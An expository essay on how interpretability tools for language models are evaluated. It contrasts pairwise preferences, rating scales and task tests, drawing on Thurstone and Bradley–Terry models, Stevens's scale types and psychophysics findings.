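# Relative Preference and Absolute Usefulness in Grading Interpretability Tools

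## Interpretability tools and three ways of grading them

An interpretability tool is a method that gives a person or an AI agent information about how an AI model works inside or why it behaves as it does. A large language model's inner workings develop during training rather than being written by hand, so developers can read its answers without knowing what produced them. A developer might use an interpretability tool to look for a hidden goal before a release, or to find out at any stage why the model answers some English questions in Russian. New tools keep replacing old ones, and researchers have several ways of grading them, which sometimes give different results.

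Suppose a team builds a tool that writes short explanations of a model's behaviour, and a year later builds a second version. The team shows judges 100 pairs of explanations, one from each version, and the judges prefer the new one 80 times. Then the team asks engineers to use the tool to find a fault planted in a model. They find it in 16 cases out of 100 with the old version and 18 with the new one. Both results can be correct, because judges can strongly prefer the new version even though engineers who rely on it still miss the fault 82 times out of 100. The team then has to decide whether this is progress, and what else it needs to know before using the tool to approve a release.

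### From activations to words

A language model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, passes these through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. The numbers in between are called activations, and the four kinds of tool below all start from them. The model that a tool examines is called the target model.

A neuron description covers the smallest piece, a neuron, which is one unit inside a layer. For every token (a word or part of a word), the neuron produces a single number, and the description is a short phrase for the kind of text that makes this number large. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote such phrases for all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and later methods work in much the same way. Researchers run a large collection of text through the target model and pick out the excerpts on which the neuron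 activates most strongly. Another language model then writes the phrase from those excerpts. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a neuron whose top excerpts include a request for a bandit algorithm in Python and a passage on the settings of Q-learning. The resulting description begins "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning".

A sparse autoencoder works on a whole activation vector, the full list of numbers at one token in one layer. It rewrites the vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

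$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction called a feature, and the weights $a_i$ are "sparse" because almost all of them are zero. The output is a list of the active features and their strengths. Features come without names, so a person or a model has to label each one by looking at the text that activates it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the text is in English, Japanese or Greek. The second release of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* includes ready-made sparse autoencoders for every layer of the open model Gemma 3.

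A list of features still leaves the user to work out what it means. An activation oracle is a language model with extra training that lets it take activations as input, together with a question in ordinary words, and put out an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do this by writing a prompt with placeholder tokens and adding one activation vector at each placeholder. If $v$ is the vector from the target model and $h$ is the oracle's own vector at that position, the oracle continues its computation with

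$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

so that the added vector always has the same length as the one already there. With activations from a movie review, the question can be "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle never sees the review. In a harder example the target model has learned to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it steers the user toward a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle gets activations from a prompt that does not contain the word, and has to name it.

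A natural-language autoencoder also produces text from an activation, but the user asks no question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$. The reconstructor receives only $z$ and produces an estimate of $h$, and training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors. If the explanation leaves out the activation's content, the reconstructor should be unable to recover it. When Claude Opus 4.6 has to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the explanation at the end of that line already mentions a rabbit, and the model goes on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The training objective does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. Anthropic's *Natural Language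 Autoencoders* (2026) warns that explanations can be wrong and gives an example in which one quotes a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the input.

### Comparing, rating and testing

All four tools produce words, or features that someone has labelled with words, so it is easy for a person or an AI model to judge which of two outputs is better. This is called a pairwise comparison, and some designs allow a tie. The win rate is the share of comparisons that an item wins, so the new version in the invented case has a win rate of 80%. The win rate depends on the opponent, and against a stronger one the same tool might win 30%. It also doesn't measure how good either item is. If one of two poor explanations is visibly a little clearer, judges may pick it nearly every time. Statistical models can use win rates to estimate a latent (unobserved) quality, but comparisons alone show only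 how the items rate relative to one another.

In an absolute rating, the judge scores one item on a stated scale and does not have to choose between items. Had the judges scored both versions' explanations at about 2 out of 7, the team would have had an early warning. That warning depends on what a 2 means to the judges, which is unclear unless the scale has anchors, fixed references that tie its points to something known. Even when the question asks about a single item, the judge may well be comparing it with others, and this is hard to avoid when the others are in view. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings and choices together. Each judge looked at five descriptions of a neuron, rated them from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

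A task test measures how well a person or an agent does a job with the tool, and scores the work against known answers. These are hard to get because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. One solution is to build a known answer into the model. Whoever trained the Taboo model knows the secret word, so researchers can check the oracle's answer against it. Another is to find the answer by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a case in which the model Gemma-3-27B misreads a short piece of code, answering that a function returns numbers from 2 to 9 when the range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters are named "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b". These runs show that renaming the parameters would change the answer. The researchers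 can then give an agent the original conversation, with or without an interpretability tool, ask how likely it is that renaming the parameters would change the answer, and score the reply.

A preference between two items is easy to confuse with a forced choice that has a correct answer, because both produce a percentage. If a judge reads a neuron description and must say which of two excerpts activated the neuron, the recorded activations show whether the judge is right. Guessing gives 50% on average, so 80 right out of 100 is good evidence that the description carries information about the neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) uses a similar test, in which a judge model reads a description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. When judges prefer the new version of a tool 80 times in 100, there is no such record to check their choices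 against, and the other 20 choices are not errors. Asking "Which explanation is more accurate?" instead does not help much, because although that question has a correct answer, the win rate still measures only opinions unless somebody checks the choices against it.

### Useful to whom, and for what

Usefulness here means how well a stated user does a stated job with the tool, measured against a threshold. The usefulness threshold is the lowest task performance that is good enough for the purpose. If a team requires engineers to find a planted fault in at least 90 cases out of 100, a tool with which they find it in only 18 fails, regardless of its win rate.

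The same output can be good enough for one job and not for another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using natural-language autoencoders to generate hypotheses about a behaviour, then checking these with other methods that may take more resources. For that purpose a tool can be wrong fairly often, as long as the right hypothesis is among those it generates and checking them is practical. An engineer who has to decide which of two causes is the real one, with no second method available, needs a much more reliable tool. Usefulness also depends on the user. A specialist who already suspects the right layer and the right prompt may learn something from a feature list that a newcomer would not, and an AI agent can read thousands of explanations that no person has time to read.

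The threshold applies to what the user and tool achieve together, so a tool can pass because of the user's own skill. If engineers find the fault in 91 out of 100 cases without any tool, they would pass the 90% rule with a useless one. To measure what the tool contributes, the team needs its uplift, which is the gain in task performance over the same person or agent without it. If the engineers in the invented case find 15 out of 100 faults unaided, the old version has an uplift of 1 percentage point and the new version an uplift of 3. The team could truthfully report that it had tripled the uplift, even though engineers using the new version still miss 82 out of 100 faults.

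So uplift is a relative measure too. It compares the tool with no tool instead of an older tool, which is a better reference for most purposes but still doesn't show whether the result is good enough. "No tool" also has to be defined, because users without the tool still have something to work with. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen and colleagues) gives its baseline agent the full transcript of the conversation. This is a demanding comparison for tools that read activations, because an activation oracle can sometimes do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that, which doesn't help a user who already has the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem text inversion.

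Uplift is still useful because it lets Karvonen and colleagues compare tools without knowing the ceiling of their test, meaning the score an agent would reach with the best available information. They could not establish that ceiling, since the effects of some prompt edits may be unpredictable until someone runs them. Without it, they can't tell whether a gain of 5 points is most of the possible improvement or a small part of it.

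A task test also measures only how well a tool does the task in the test. The same paper points out that predicting the outcome has no value in itself, because anyone who can run the target model could rename the parameters and look at the answer. It defends the task as a proxy for questions that no one can check, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. A high score does not establish how well the tool would answer those questions.

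### Format, reference and criterion

Two evaluations of the same tools can differ in their response format, reference and criterion. The response format is what the judge or user gives, either a choice or a score. The reference is what the tool is compared with, which can be another tool, no tool, or a fixed standard. The criterion is the quality being evaluated, such as clarity, match to the model's behaviour, or help with a task.

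The term "pairwise" does not settle all of these, though people often treat it as if it did. A judge can rate how much better one explanation is than another on a scale from −3 to 3, which is a score with another tool as its reference. The forced choice between two excerpts is a choice with a fixed standard.

The criterion is probably the easiest to overlook, because words like "quality" don't specify it. Choi and colleagues grade a neuron description by its fidelity, meaning how well it matches what the neuron does. A second model reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The new text includes random passages, so a description that is too broad loses points for predicting activity where there is none. The description of the reinforcement-learning neuron scored 0.83, and a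 human's description of the same neuron scored 0.74, though readers might still prefer the human's.

Even fidelity involves several criteria. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron that pushes the model toward the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. That description could be accurate about the neuron's inputs and still not help someone who wants to know its effect on the output. Bauer and colleagues score activation oracles separately for vagueness and for hallucination. An oracle that does better on vagueness may do worse on hallucination, because specific claims give a judge more to mark as false.

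Sorting the evaluations above this way shows that they differ more than their scores suggest. The table also includes an evaluation by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who test whether explanations recover information that the researchers expect an activation to contain. They use it to track a natural-language autoencoder during training, and note that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all of these tests.

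| Evaluation | Response format | Reference | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, pick the best | Choice | The four other descriptions | Overall quality of the description |
| Lee and colleagues, rate from 1 to 5 | Score | Points on the scale | Overall quality of the description |
| Choi and colleagues, predicted activations | Score | The neuron's real activations | Fidelity |
| Karvonen and colleagues, prompt edits | Probability that a claim is true | The same agent with only the transcript | Help in predicting behaviour |
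| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, recovery of information | Score | Other stages of training | Presence of expected information |

Two evaluations can disagree because of a difference in any of the three. In the invented case, all three changed at once. The judges chose between the new version and the old one, and we will assume the team asked them about clarity. The engineers' work was scored against a fixed standard for finding the fault. Nobody can tell from 80 wins and 18 faults which change caused the disagreement.

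The team could find out by changing fewer things at a time. It might ask the same judges to rate the clarity of each explanation from 1 to 7. Average ratings of 2.1 for the old version and 2.6 for the new would suggest that the problem is the reference: the new explanations are clearer than the old ones, but both are unclear. Averages of 5.5 and 6.4 would mean that the problem is the criterion, since both versions are clear but their clarity isn't helping anyone find the fault. The old version might also get the higher rating, even though the same judges chose the new one 80 times. The change in format could explain this, but so could the change in reference, because judges who see one explanation at a time no longer have the other to compare it with. Having the judges rate both explanations side by side would restore the old reference, so that only the format differs.

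## What can be inferred from comparisons and from ratings

The team in the invented case knows that judges chose the new version 80 times in 100. It wants to know how much better the new explanations are, and whether they are good enough to work with. To infer quality from those choices, it needs a model of how judges choose, and the team's conclusions will depend on that model's assumptions.

### From choices to latent quality

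Most such models go back to 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the observation that people are inconsistent: a judge who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions will not always pick the same one. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes must vary from one occasion to the next. In the model, each sample has a typical value μ, its latent quality, and the impressions spread around it in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On each occasion the judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, and ties are not allowed. The chance that A wins is then

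$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

The function Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so that Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The letter r stands for the correlation between the two impressions. It is positive if, for example, a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both samples. The simplest of Thurstone's five versions of the law, Case V, assumes that every item has the same σ and that r is zero:

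$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The team can reverse this calculation to get the gap between the two versions from the win rate. A win rate of 80% corresponds to 0.84 standard deviations, and multiplying by √2 puts the new version 1.19σ above the old one.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented a close relative of this model in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

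$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}, \qquad \beta = \ln p$$

The form on the right uses the logarithm of strength and shows that only the difference between the two items matters, as in Thurstone's model. The two models usually give similar answers. For example, if A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C just as often, A should beat C 92% of the time under Case V and 91% under Bradley–Terry.

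Predictions like this also let us test the model. If judges chose A over C only 60% of the time, one number per item could not explain their choices. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone describes the law's unit as frankly subjective but adds that the law provides formal checks of internal consistency. Comparing the third win rate with the prediction is one such check. With only two items there is no third win rate, so the team's figure of 1.19σ depends entirely on the model.

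Elo scores, which chess players use and which some AI leaderboards have borrowed, are the Bradley–Terry model in different units:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

An 80% win rate corresponds to a lead of 241 points, whether the two scores are 1,000 and 1,241 or 2,000 and 2,241.

### Why comparisons have no zero

This is true of all three formulas. Take Case V and add the same constant c to the latent quality of every item:

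$$\frac{(\mu_A + c) - (\mu_B + c)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B + c - c}{\sigma\sqrt{2}} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}$$

The constant cancels, so the probability doesn't change. In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying every strength by the same positive number also leaves the probability unchanged, because the number cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

Suppose that σ is 1 and that the old and new versions have latent qualities of 1 and 2. The new version wins with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%. If the latent qualities are 6 and 7, the win rate is again 76%. If explanations need a latent quality of 5 to be good enough for the engineers' work, both versions fail in the first case and both pass in the second, even though the win rate is the same. Collecting more comparisons or adding more tools would not distinguish these cases, because c cancels for every pair.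 The team would need outside information, such as the usefulness of at least one of the items. Thurstone was explicit about this, and suggested picking any one item and calling its value zero.

The wording of a question can make a relative preference look like a judgment of absolute quality. In *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025), professional designers and developers compared websites that ten AI tools had built from the same written briefs. They were asked "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" and had to choose one of the two sites, even if they would have delivered neither. Their choices therefore don't show whether either site met a professional standard. Every tool started with a rating of 25, and after 4,075 comparisons the ratings ran from about 21 to 30, with an average of 24.9. The average would have stayed near 25 whether all ten tools were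 excellent or all were terrible. *UI-Bench* describes its results as relative rankings and makes no claim about how the tools compare with human designers.

The ten win rates, which range from 39% to 67.5%, average 50%. They could hardly do otherwise, since every comparison produces one win and one loss. The same arithmetic applies when judges pick the best of several items. If there are k items and $s_i$ is the share of judgements in which item i is chosen best, then

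$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i = 1 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i = \frac{1}{k}$$

Lee and colleagues showed their judges five descriptions of each neuron, so the average share had to be 20%, whether the descriptions were random phrases or perfect.

### A higher win rate with a smaller gain

Comparisons do carry some information about how large a difference is, but the unit is σ, and σ depends on the judges as well as the items. Imagine a first team whose judges are casual readers with quite variable impressions, so that σ is 1. Its new version raises latent quality from 1 to 2 and wins 76% of the time. A second team uses trained judges who follow a detailed rubric, with a σ of only 0.2 on the same latent scale, and its new version is better by 0.3. It wins with probability

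$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.3}{0.2\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.06) \approx 86\%$$

The second team has the higher win rate but less than a third of the first team's gain. Neither team could discover this from its own comparisons. The teams would calculate gains of 1σ and 1.5σ, without knowing that σ is five times larger in the first study.

Something similar can happen within one study if r is not zero, contrary to Case V's assumption. Take two explanations that are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. A judge's opinion of the shared text raises or lowers both impressions together, so r is close to 1. With σ at 1, r at 0.98 and a difference of 0.3, the denominator in the full law is 0.2, and the judge prefers the correctly spelled explanation with probability Φ(1.5), or 93%. A team that assumed Case V would infer a difference of 2.1 from that 93%, which is seven times the true difference.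 Thurstone thought zero was a safe assumption for complex items such as handwriting samples, but it seems less safe for successive versions of a tool, which may produce much of the same text.

The law also describes a single judge who makes the same comparison many times, but a team is more likely to ask many judges once each. Thurstone accepted this substitution as long as the group is not "split in some curious way". Eighty wins in 100 could come from judges who all lean toward the new version to the same degree, or from 80 judges who would always choose the new version and 20 who would always choose the old one. If those 20 are the people who debug models for a living, the tool's intended users prefer the old version despite the 80% result.

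### When no single ranking fits

All of these models give each item one number, so if they rank A above B and B above C, they must rank A above C. People's choices can violate this rule. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to show this. The first paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24. Each subsequent gamble paid 25 cents less and had a chance 1/24 higher, ending at $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. The students saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, so that small differences were hard to judge.

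Eight students compared every pair 20 times. One of them chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80% and the fourth over the fifth 85%. Case V would predict that this student would choose the first gamble over the fifth more than 99.9% of the time, but the student did so 15% of the time. Students like this one seem to have chosen by the payoff when the chances of winning looked about the same, and by the chances when they were clearly different. Another student described this rule in an interview afterwards, but did not think it would lead to circular choices.

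Judges of explanations could easily follow a rule like this. Suppose they prefer the more readable explanation unless the accuracy of the two differs by more than 5 points:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Readability (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 3 |
| 2 | 64 | 6 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 |

Version 2 beats version 1, and version 3 beats version 2, because the accuracies in each pair are only 4 points apart. But version 1 beats version 3, because their accuracies differ by 8 points. A team that compares each version only with its predecessor would record two improvements and end up with a tool that the same judges like less than the original.

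How often people really have circular preferences is disputed. Tversky had selected the eight students from a group of 18 because a first session suggested that they would behave this way, and six of them did. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that circular win rates are weak evidence. They imagine an adviser who always picks the meeting place closest to that day's classroom. The adviser teaches in three different buildings, and over time chooses place A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. On any given day, though, the adviser has a perfectly consistent ranking. Choices that come from a changing mixture of consistent rankings must satisfy

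$$P(x \text{ beats } y) + P(y \text{ beats } z) - P(x \text{ beats } z) \le 1$$

for every three items, and Regenwetter and colleagues found that most of the available data do, allowing for chance. The question didn't end there. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, returned to Tversky's data and four replications. According to their summary of earlier analyses, about a quarter of the participants in the replications show strong evidence against even this mixture of rankings. Since all these studies used gambles that Tversky had designed to produce circles, they say little about how often judges of interpretability tools would produce them.

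A leaderboard can hide a circle of preferences, whether it comes from a trade-off that individual judges are making or from a disagreement between groups of them. A panel made up of three equal groups, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, produces the same win rates as the adviser. Two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each item wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and the leaderboard shows a tie. Publishing the win rate for every pair alongside the scores would let readers see the circle.

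### What the numbers on a rating scale mean

Unlike comparisons, ratings give each explanation its own number, but how that number can be used depends on how it was assigned. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens proposed to count any rule-governed assignment of numerals as measurement, and then to ask what kind of scale the rules produce. The test is how much one can change the numbers without losing the information the scale provides.

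| Scale | Example | Changes that do no harm | What the numbers show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers of football players | Any swap that keeps different things different | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Which is greater |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | How differences compare |
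| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | How many times greater |

The latent qualities inferred from comparisons form an interval scale at best, since their zero and unit are conventions. A new version with a latent quality of 2 cannot be called "twice as good" as an old one with a latent quality of 1, because the values 7 and 6 fit the same choices equally well.

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal unless somebody shows that the steps between them are equal, so the version with the higher average may not be clearer on average. Suppose that 100 judges rate clarity. All of them give the old version a 3, while the new version gets fifty 2s and fifty 5s. The new version has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.0. But the step from 2 to 3 may be larger than the others, because that is where an explanation becomes understandable. If the five categories should be valued at 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8,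 their order is unchanged, but the old version now averages 6 and the new one 5.

Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should average ordinal scores, but that banning the practice would probably do no good because it often gives useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the four types to guide statistical software, partly because this ignores decades of work in data analysis. Even if they are right about software, the reversal above is still a concern because it follows from arithmetic.

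A team can check whether the ranking of two averages depends on how the scale's categories are spaced. For each point on the scale, it calculates the share of each version's ratings at or below that point. If one version's share is never larger than the other's, and is smaller at some point, its average will be higher however the categories are spaced. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing for this pattern, called stochastic dominance, before comparing averages. In one of its invented examples, college students and Marines report how often they feel sad, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always". The students average 3.6 and the Marines 2.75, but 30% of the Marines are always sad, compared with 20% of the students, so neither group can simply be called sadder. Dominance also fails when one tool's explanations are more often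 excellent and more often useless than another's, and the team would want to know about both differences.

### Categories with boundaries

There is also a model of ratings that corresponds to Thurstone's model of choices. The judge again has an impression that varies around μ with standard deviation σ, and also has a series of boundaries, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, which divide the latent scale into categories. The rating is the category into which the impression falls:

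$$P(\text{rating} = k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The lowest category has no lower boundary and the highest has no upper one. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), μ is 0, σ is 1, and category 2 runs from −1 to 1, so the chance of a 2 is 84% minus 16%, or 68%. The boundaries are estimated from the data, so the categories can have different widths.

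Averages can mislead in this model even when the boundaries are evenly spaced. Place them at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and compare a steady version of a tool (μ = 4.5, σ = 0.5) with an erratic one (μ = 5, σ = 2):

| Version | Latent mean | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.5 | 2% | 48% | 50% | 4.5 |
| Erratic | 5.0 | 23% | 17% | 60% | 4.2 |

The erratic version has the higher latent mean but the lower average rating, because its best explanations can't score above 5, however good they are, while its worst ones pull the average down. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, demonstrate reversals of this kind, and cases where averages show a difference that does not exist or miss a real one. Averaging several rating questions does not fix the problem. They also looked at articles in three psychology journals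 that mentioned Likert scales, and found that every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the ratings as ordinary numbers.

The team need not always prefer the version with the higher latent mean. The erratic version gets more 5s but also far more low ratings, so neither dominates, and an engineer might reasonably want the steady one.

Like comparisons, ratings don't determine a zero point, because adding c to every μ and every boundary τ leaves each τ − μ, and so each probability, unchanged. But ratings show where an item lies relative to the judges' boundaries, which win rates don't. If both versions improved by 5 units and the boundaries stayed in place, the ratings would go up but the win rate between the versions would stay at 76%. Ratings can therefore show an improvement shared by all the items, provided that the judges' boundaries stay fixed. The boundaries often move, because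 judges' ratings also depend on what else they have seen.

Even a stable boundary only reflects how judges use the scale. If 4 is labeled "useful", an average of 4 means that judges tend to call the explanations useful, but the engineers may still find only 18 faults in 100 with them. To treat 4 as a usefulness threshold, the team would need evidence that connects ratings to performance. For example, tests might show that engineers find the required 90 faults in 100 with explanations rated 4 or higher and fall short with lower-rated ones. A 4 would then be the threshold for those engineers and that kind of fault, and the team would have to check again before using it for a different job.

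### Is quality a quantity at all?

The discussion so far depends on the assumption that explanations have an amount of quality, which choices and ratings measure imperfectly. Some measurement theorists think this assumption needs proof. In the representational view, which David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed in *Foundations of Measurement*, numbers represent observable relations. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe two problems that this view has to solve. The first is to show that numbers can represent the observed relations. The second is to find out how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers, which determines the type of scale.

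Length is the standard example of a measurable quantity. Laying rods side by side shows which is longer, and laying them end to end gives a rod whose length is the sum of the two. If these operations obey a few rules, numbers can represent length on a ratio scale. Even an ordinal scale has requirements, including transitivity, so a judge with truly circular preferences gives no basis for a ranking. A scale with meaningful distances requires more. Explanations have no obvious counterpart to laying rods end to end, since two clear explanations in a row do not make one that is twice as clear.

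The psychologist Joel Michell made this a general objection. He argued that whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, and that psychologists had mostly assumed the answer. Stevens's broad definition of measurement made the question easy to skip, because any consistent rule for assigning numbers would count as measurement. People may be able to rank explanations by clarity even if there is no fact about whether A is clearer than B by as much as B is clearer than C.

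The objection applies directly to Thurstone's law, in which all the information about distance comes from inconsistent judgments. If σ shrank to zero, every win rate would be 0% or 100%, and only the order would remain. It would be strange if more careful judging removed the evidence that quality comes in amounts. Michell raised a similar problem for Rasch models, which are used in educational testing and closely related to Bradley–Terry. Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined its spacing so that the impressions would form normal distributions.

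One reply is that a quantity can be measured without laying things end to end. In 1964 Luce and John Tukey showed that trade-offs between two factors can be enough. Suppose that clarity depends on wording and layout, and judges rank every combination. A wording that ranks above another with one layout should rank above it with every layout. If the ranking passes this test and some stricter ones, each wording and each layout can be given a number so that the sums reproduce the ranking, and the differences between these numbers are meaningful. Michell accepted tests of this kind and complained that psychologists rarely ran them.

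In 2004, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argued instead that models with latent variables already contain the hypothesis of quantity, and that researchers test it whenever they check whether the model fits. Checking the prediction that A beats C 92% of the time would be such a test. Michell's side can respond that the prediction also depends on the normal distribution, the equal σ and the zero correlation, so a good fit supports all the assumptions together and not the hypothesis of quantity in particular. Luce and Suppes take a middle position. They agree with the critics of the 1940s that the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit psychology, but reject their conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible. They also report that when people have to identify sounds from a set, the estimated σ is about three times as large with seven sounds as with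 two, which should worry anyone who uses σ as a unit.

Even if Michell is right, a tool developer can still say much of what they want to say, including which version judges prefer and whether engineers find a fault. Claims about the size of a gain in latent quality might not be justified, such as that progress has slowed because this year's version improved by 0.5σ and last year's by 1σ. The table shows which claims each kind of data can support. Its last row covers task tests, which don't need a latent scale because they count correct answers.

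| Data | Order | Size of difference | Ratio | Passing a usefulness threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate for one pair | Yes, for those judges | Only by assuming a model that one win rate cannot test | No | No |
| Win rates for many pairs, with a Thurstone or Bradley–Terry model | Yes, if the choices are not circular | In units of σ or log-odds, if the model fits and quality is a quantity | No; ratios of strengths are only odds of winning | No |
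| Share chosen best of k | Yes, within that set | No | No | No |
| Ratings as ordered categories | Yes, if one item dominates the other | No | No | Only with evidence that ties a category to task performance |
| Ratings with an ordered-threshold model | Yes, for latent means | In units of σ, under the same conditions as for comparisons | No | Only with evidence that ties a boundary to task performance |
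| Task test with known answers | Yes, for that task | Yes, in percentage points | Yes, for counts such as faults found | Yes, if the threshold is for the same task and users |

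## How context changes judgements in psychophysics experiments

Ratings can track progress only if judges use the scale the same way from year to year. This is hard to check for explanations because nobody can measure how clear an explanation really is. Psychophysicists, who study how sensations depend on physical stimuli, can weigh an object or measure the frequency of a tone and compare people's judgements with the true value. Their experiments show that people are very good at comparing two things but surprisingly bad at placing one thing on a scale.

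### Differences that people can just notice

In the 1830s the physiologist Ernst Weber had people lift pairs of weights and say which was heavier. What mattered was the size of the difference relative to the weights, rather than the number of grams. Psychologists call the smallest difference that people can reliably detect the just noticeable difference. One common definition of "reliably" is a correct answer 75% of the time, which is halfway between guessing and perfect performance. According to Weber's law, the just noticeable difference ΔI is a fixed fraction k of the starting intensity I:

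$$\Delta I = kI$$

For lifted weights, k is about 0.02. A person holding 100 grams will just notice another 2 grams, while a person holding a kilogram needs another 20. Each just noticeable step multiplies the weight by 1.02, so the number of steps between 100 grams and a kilogram is

$$n = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.02} \approx 116$$

With enough repeated comparisons, people could therefore put more than a hundred weights in the right order.

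One just noticeable difference is still a very small amount of weight, and a win rate can reflect a similarly small difference. In Thurstone's Case V, a 75% chance of picking the heavier weight corresponds to a gap of 0.95σ, so the gap of 1.19σ between the two versions in the invented case is one and a quarter just noticeable differences. People comparing a 100-gram weight with a 102.5-gram weight would pick the heavier one about as often as the preferred version wins in that case.

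### Identifying one item at a time

In an absolute identification task, the experimenter gives each stimulus a number, presents the stimuli one at a time, and asks the participant for each one's number. Miller (1956) reviewed such experiments in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, including one in which Irwin Pollack used tones from 100 to 8,000 cycles per second and told listeners the right answer after each response. Listeners never confused the tones when there were only two or three, rarely did when there were four, and often made mistakes when there were five or more.

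Miller measured performance in bits. Identifying one of n equally likely tones without error takes log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two tones and 3.8 bits for fourteen. As Pollack added tones, the information in the listeners' answers rose to about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly, and then levelled off. The limit for loudness was about five levels, and for the saltiness of water about four. People did best at judging the position of a pointer on a line, where they could distinguish 10 to 15 positions. The average for all the stimuli Miller considered was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories.

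People can hear much finer differences when they compare two tones directly, so poor hearing doesn't explain this result. Even if they needed steps of 1%, Pollack's range would have room for 440 of them. Spreading the tones out doesn't help much either. Pollack changed the width of the range by a factor of about 20, and the limit barely changed. Listeners who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another can't identify all ten in a single series, although each tone sounds the same as before.

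A finer response scale doesn't make people's judgements more informative. Harold Hake and Wendell Garner asked people to judge where a pointer stood between two marks. In one version people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other only with the positions that actually occurred. In both versions, the answers carried about 3.25 bits of information about the pointer's position. A team that replaces a 7-point clarity scale with a 100-point one will probably not learn much more from it.

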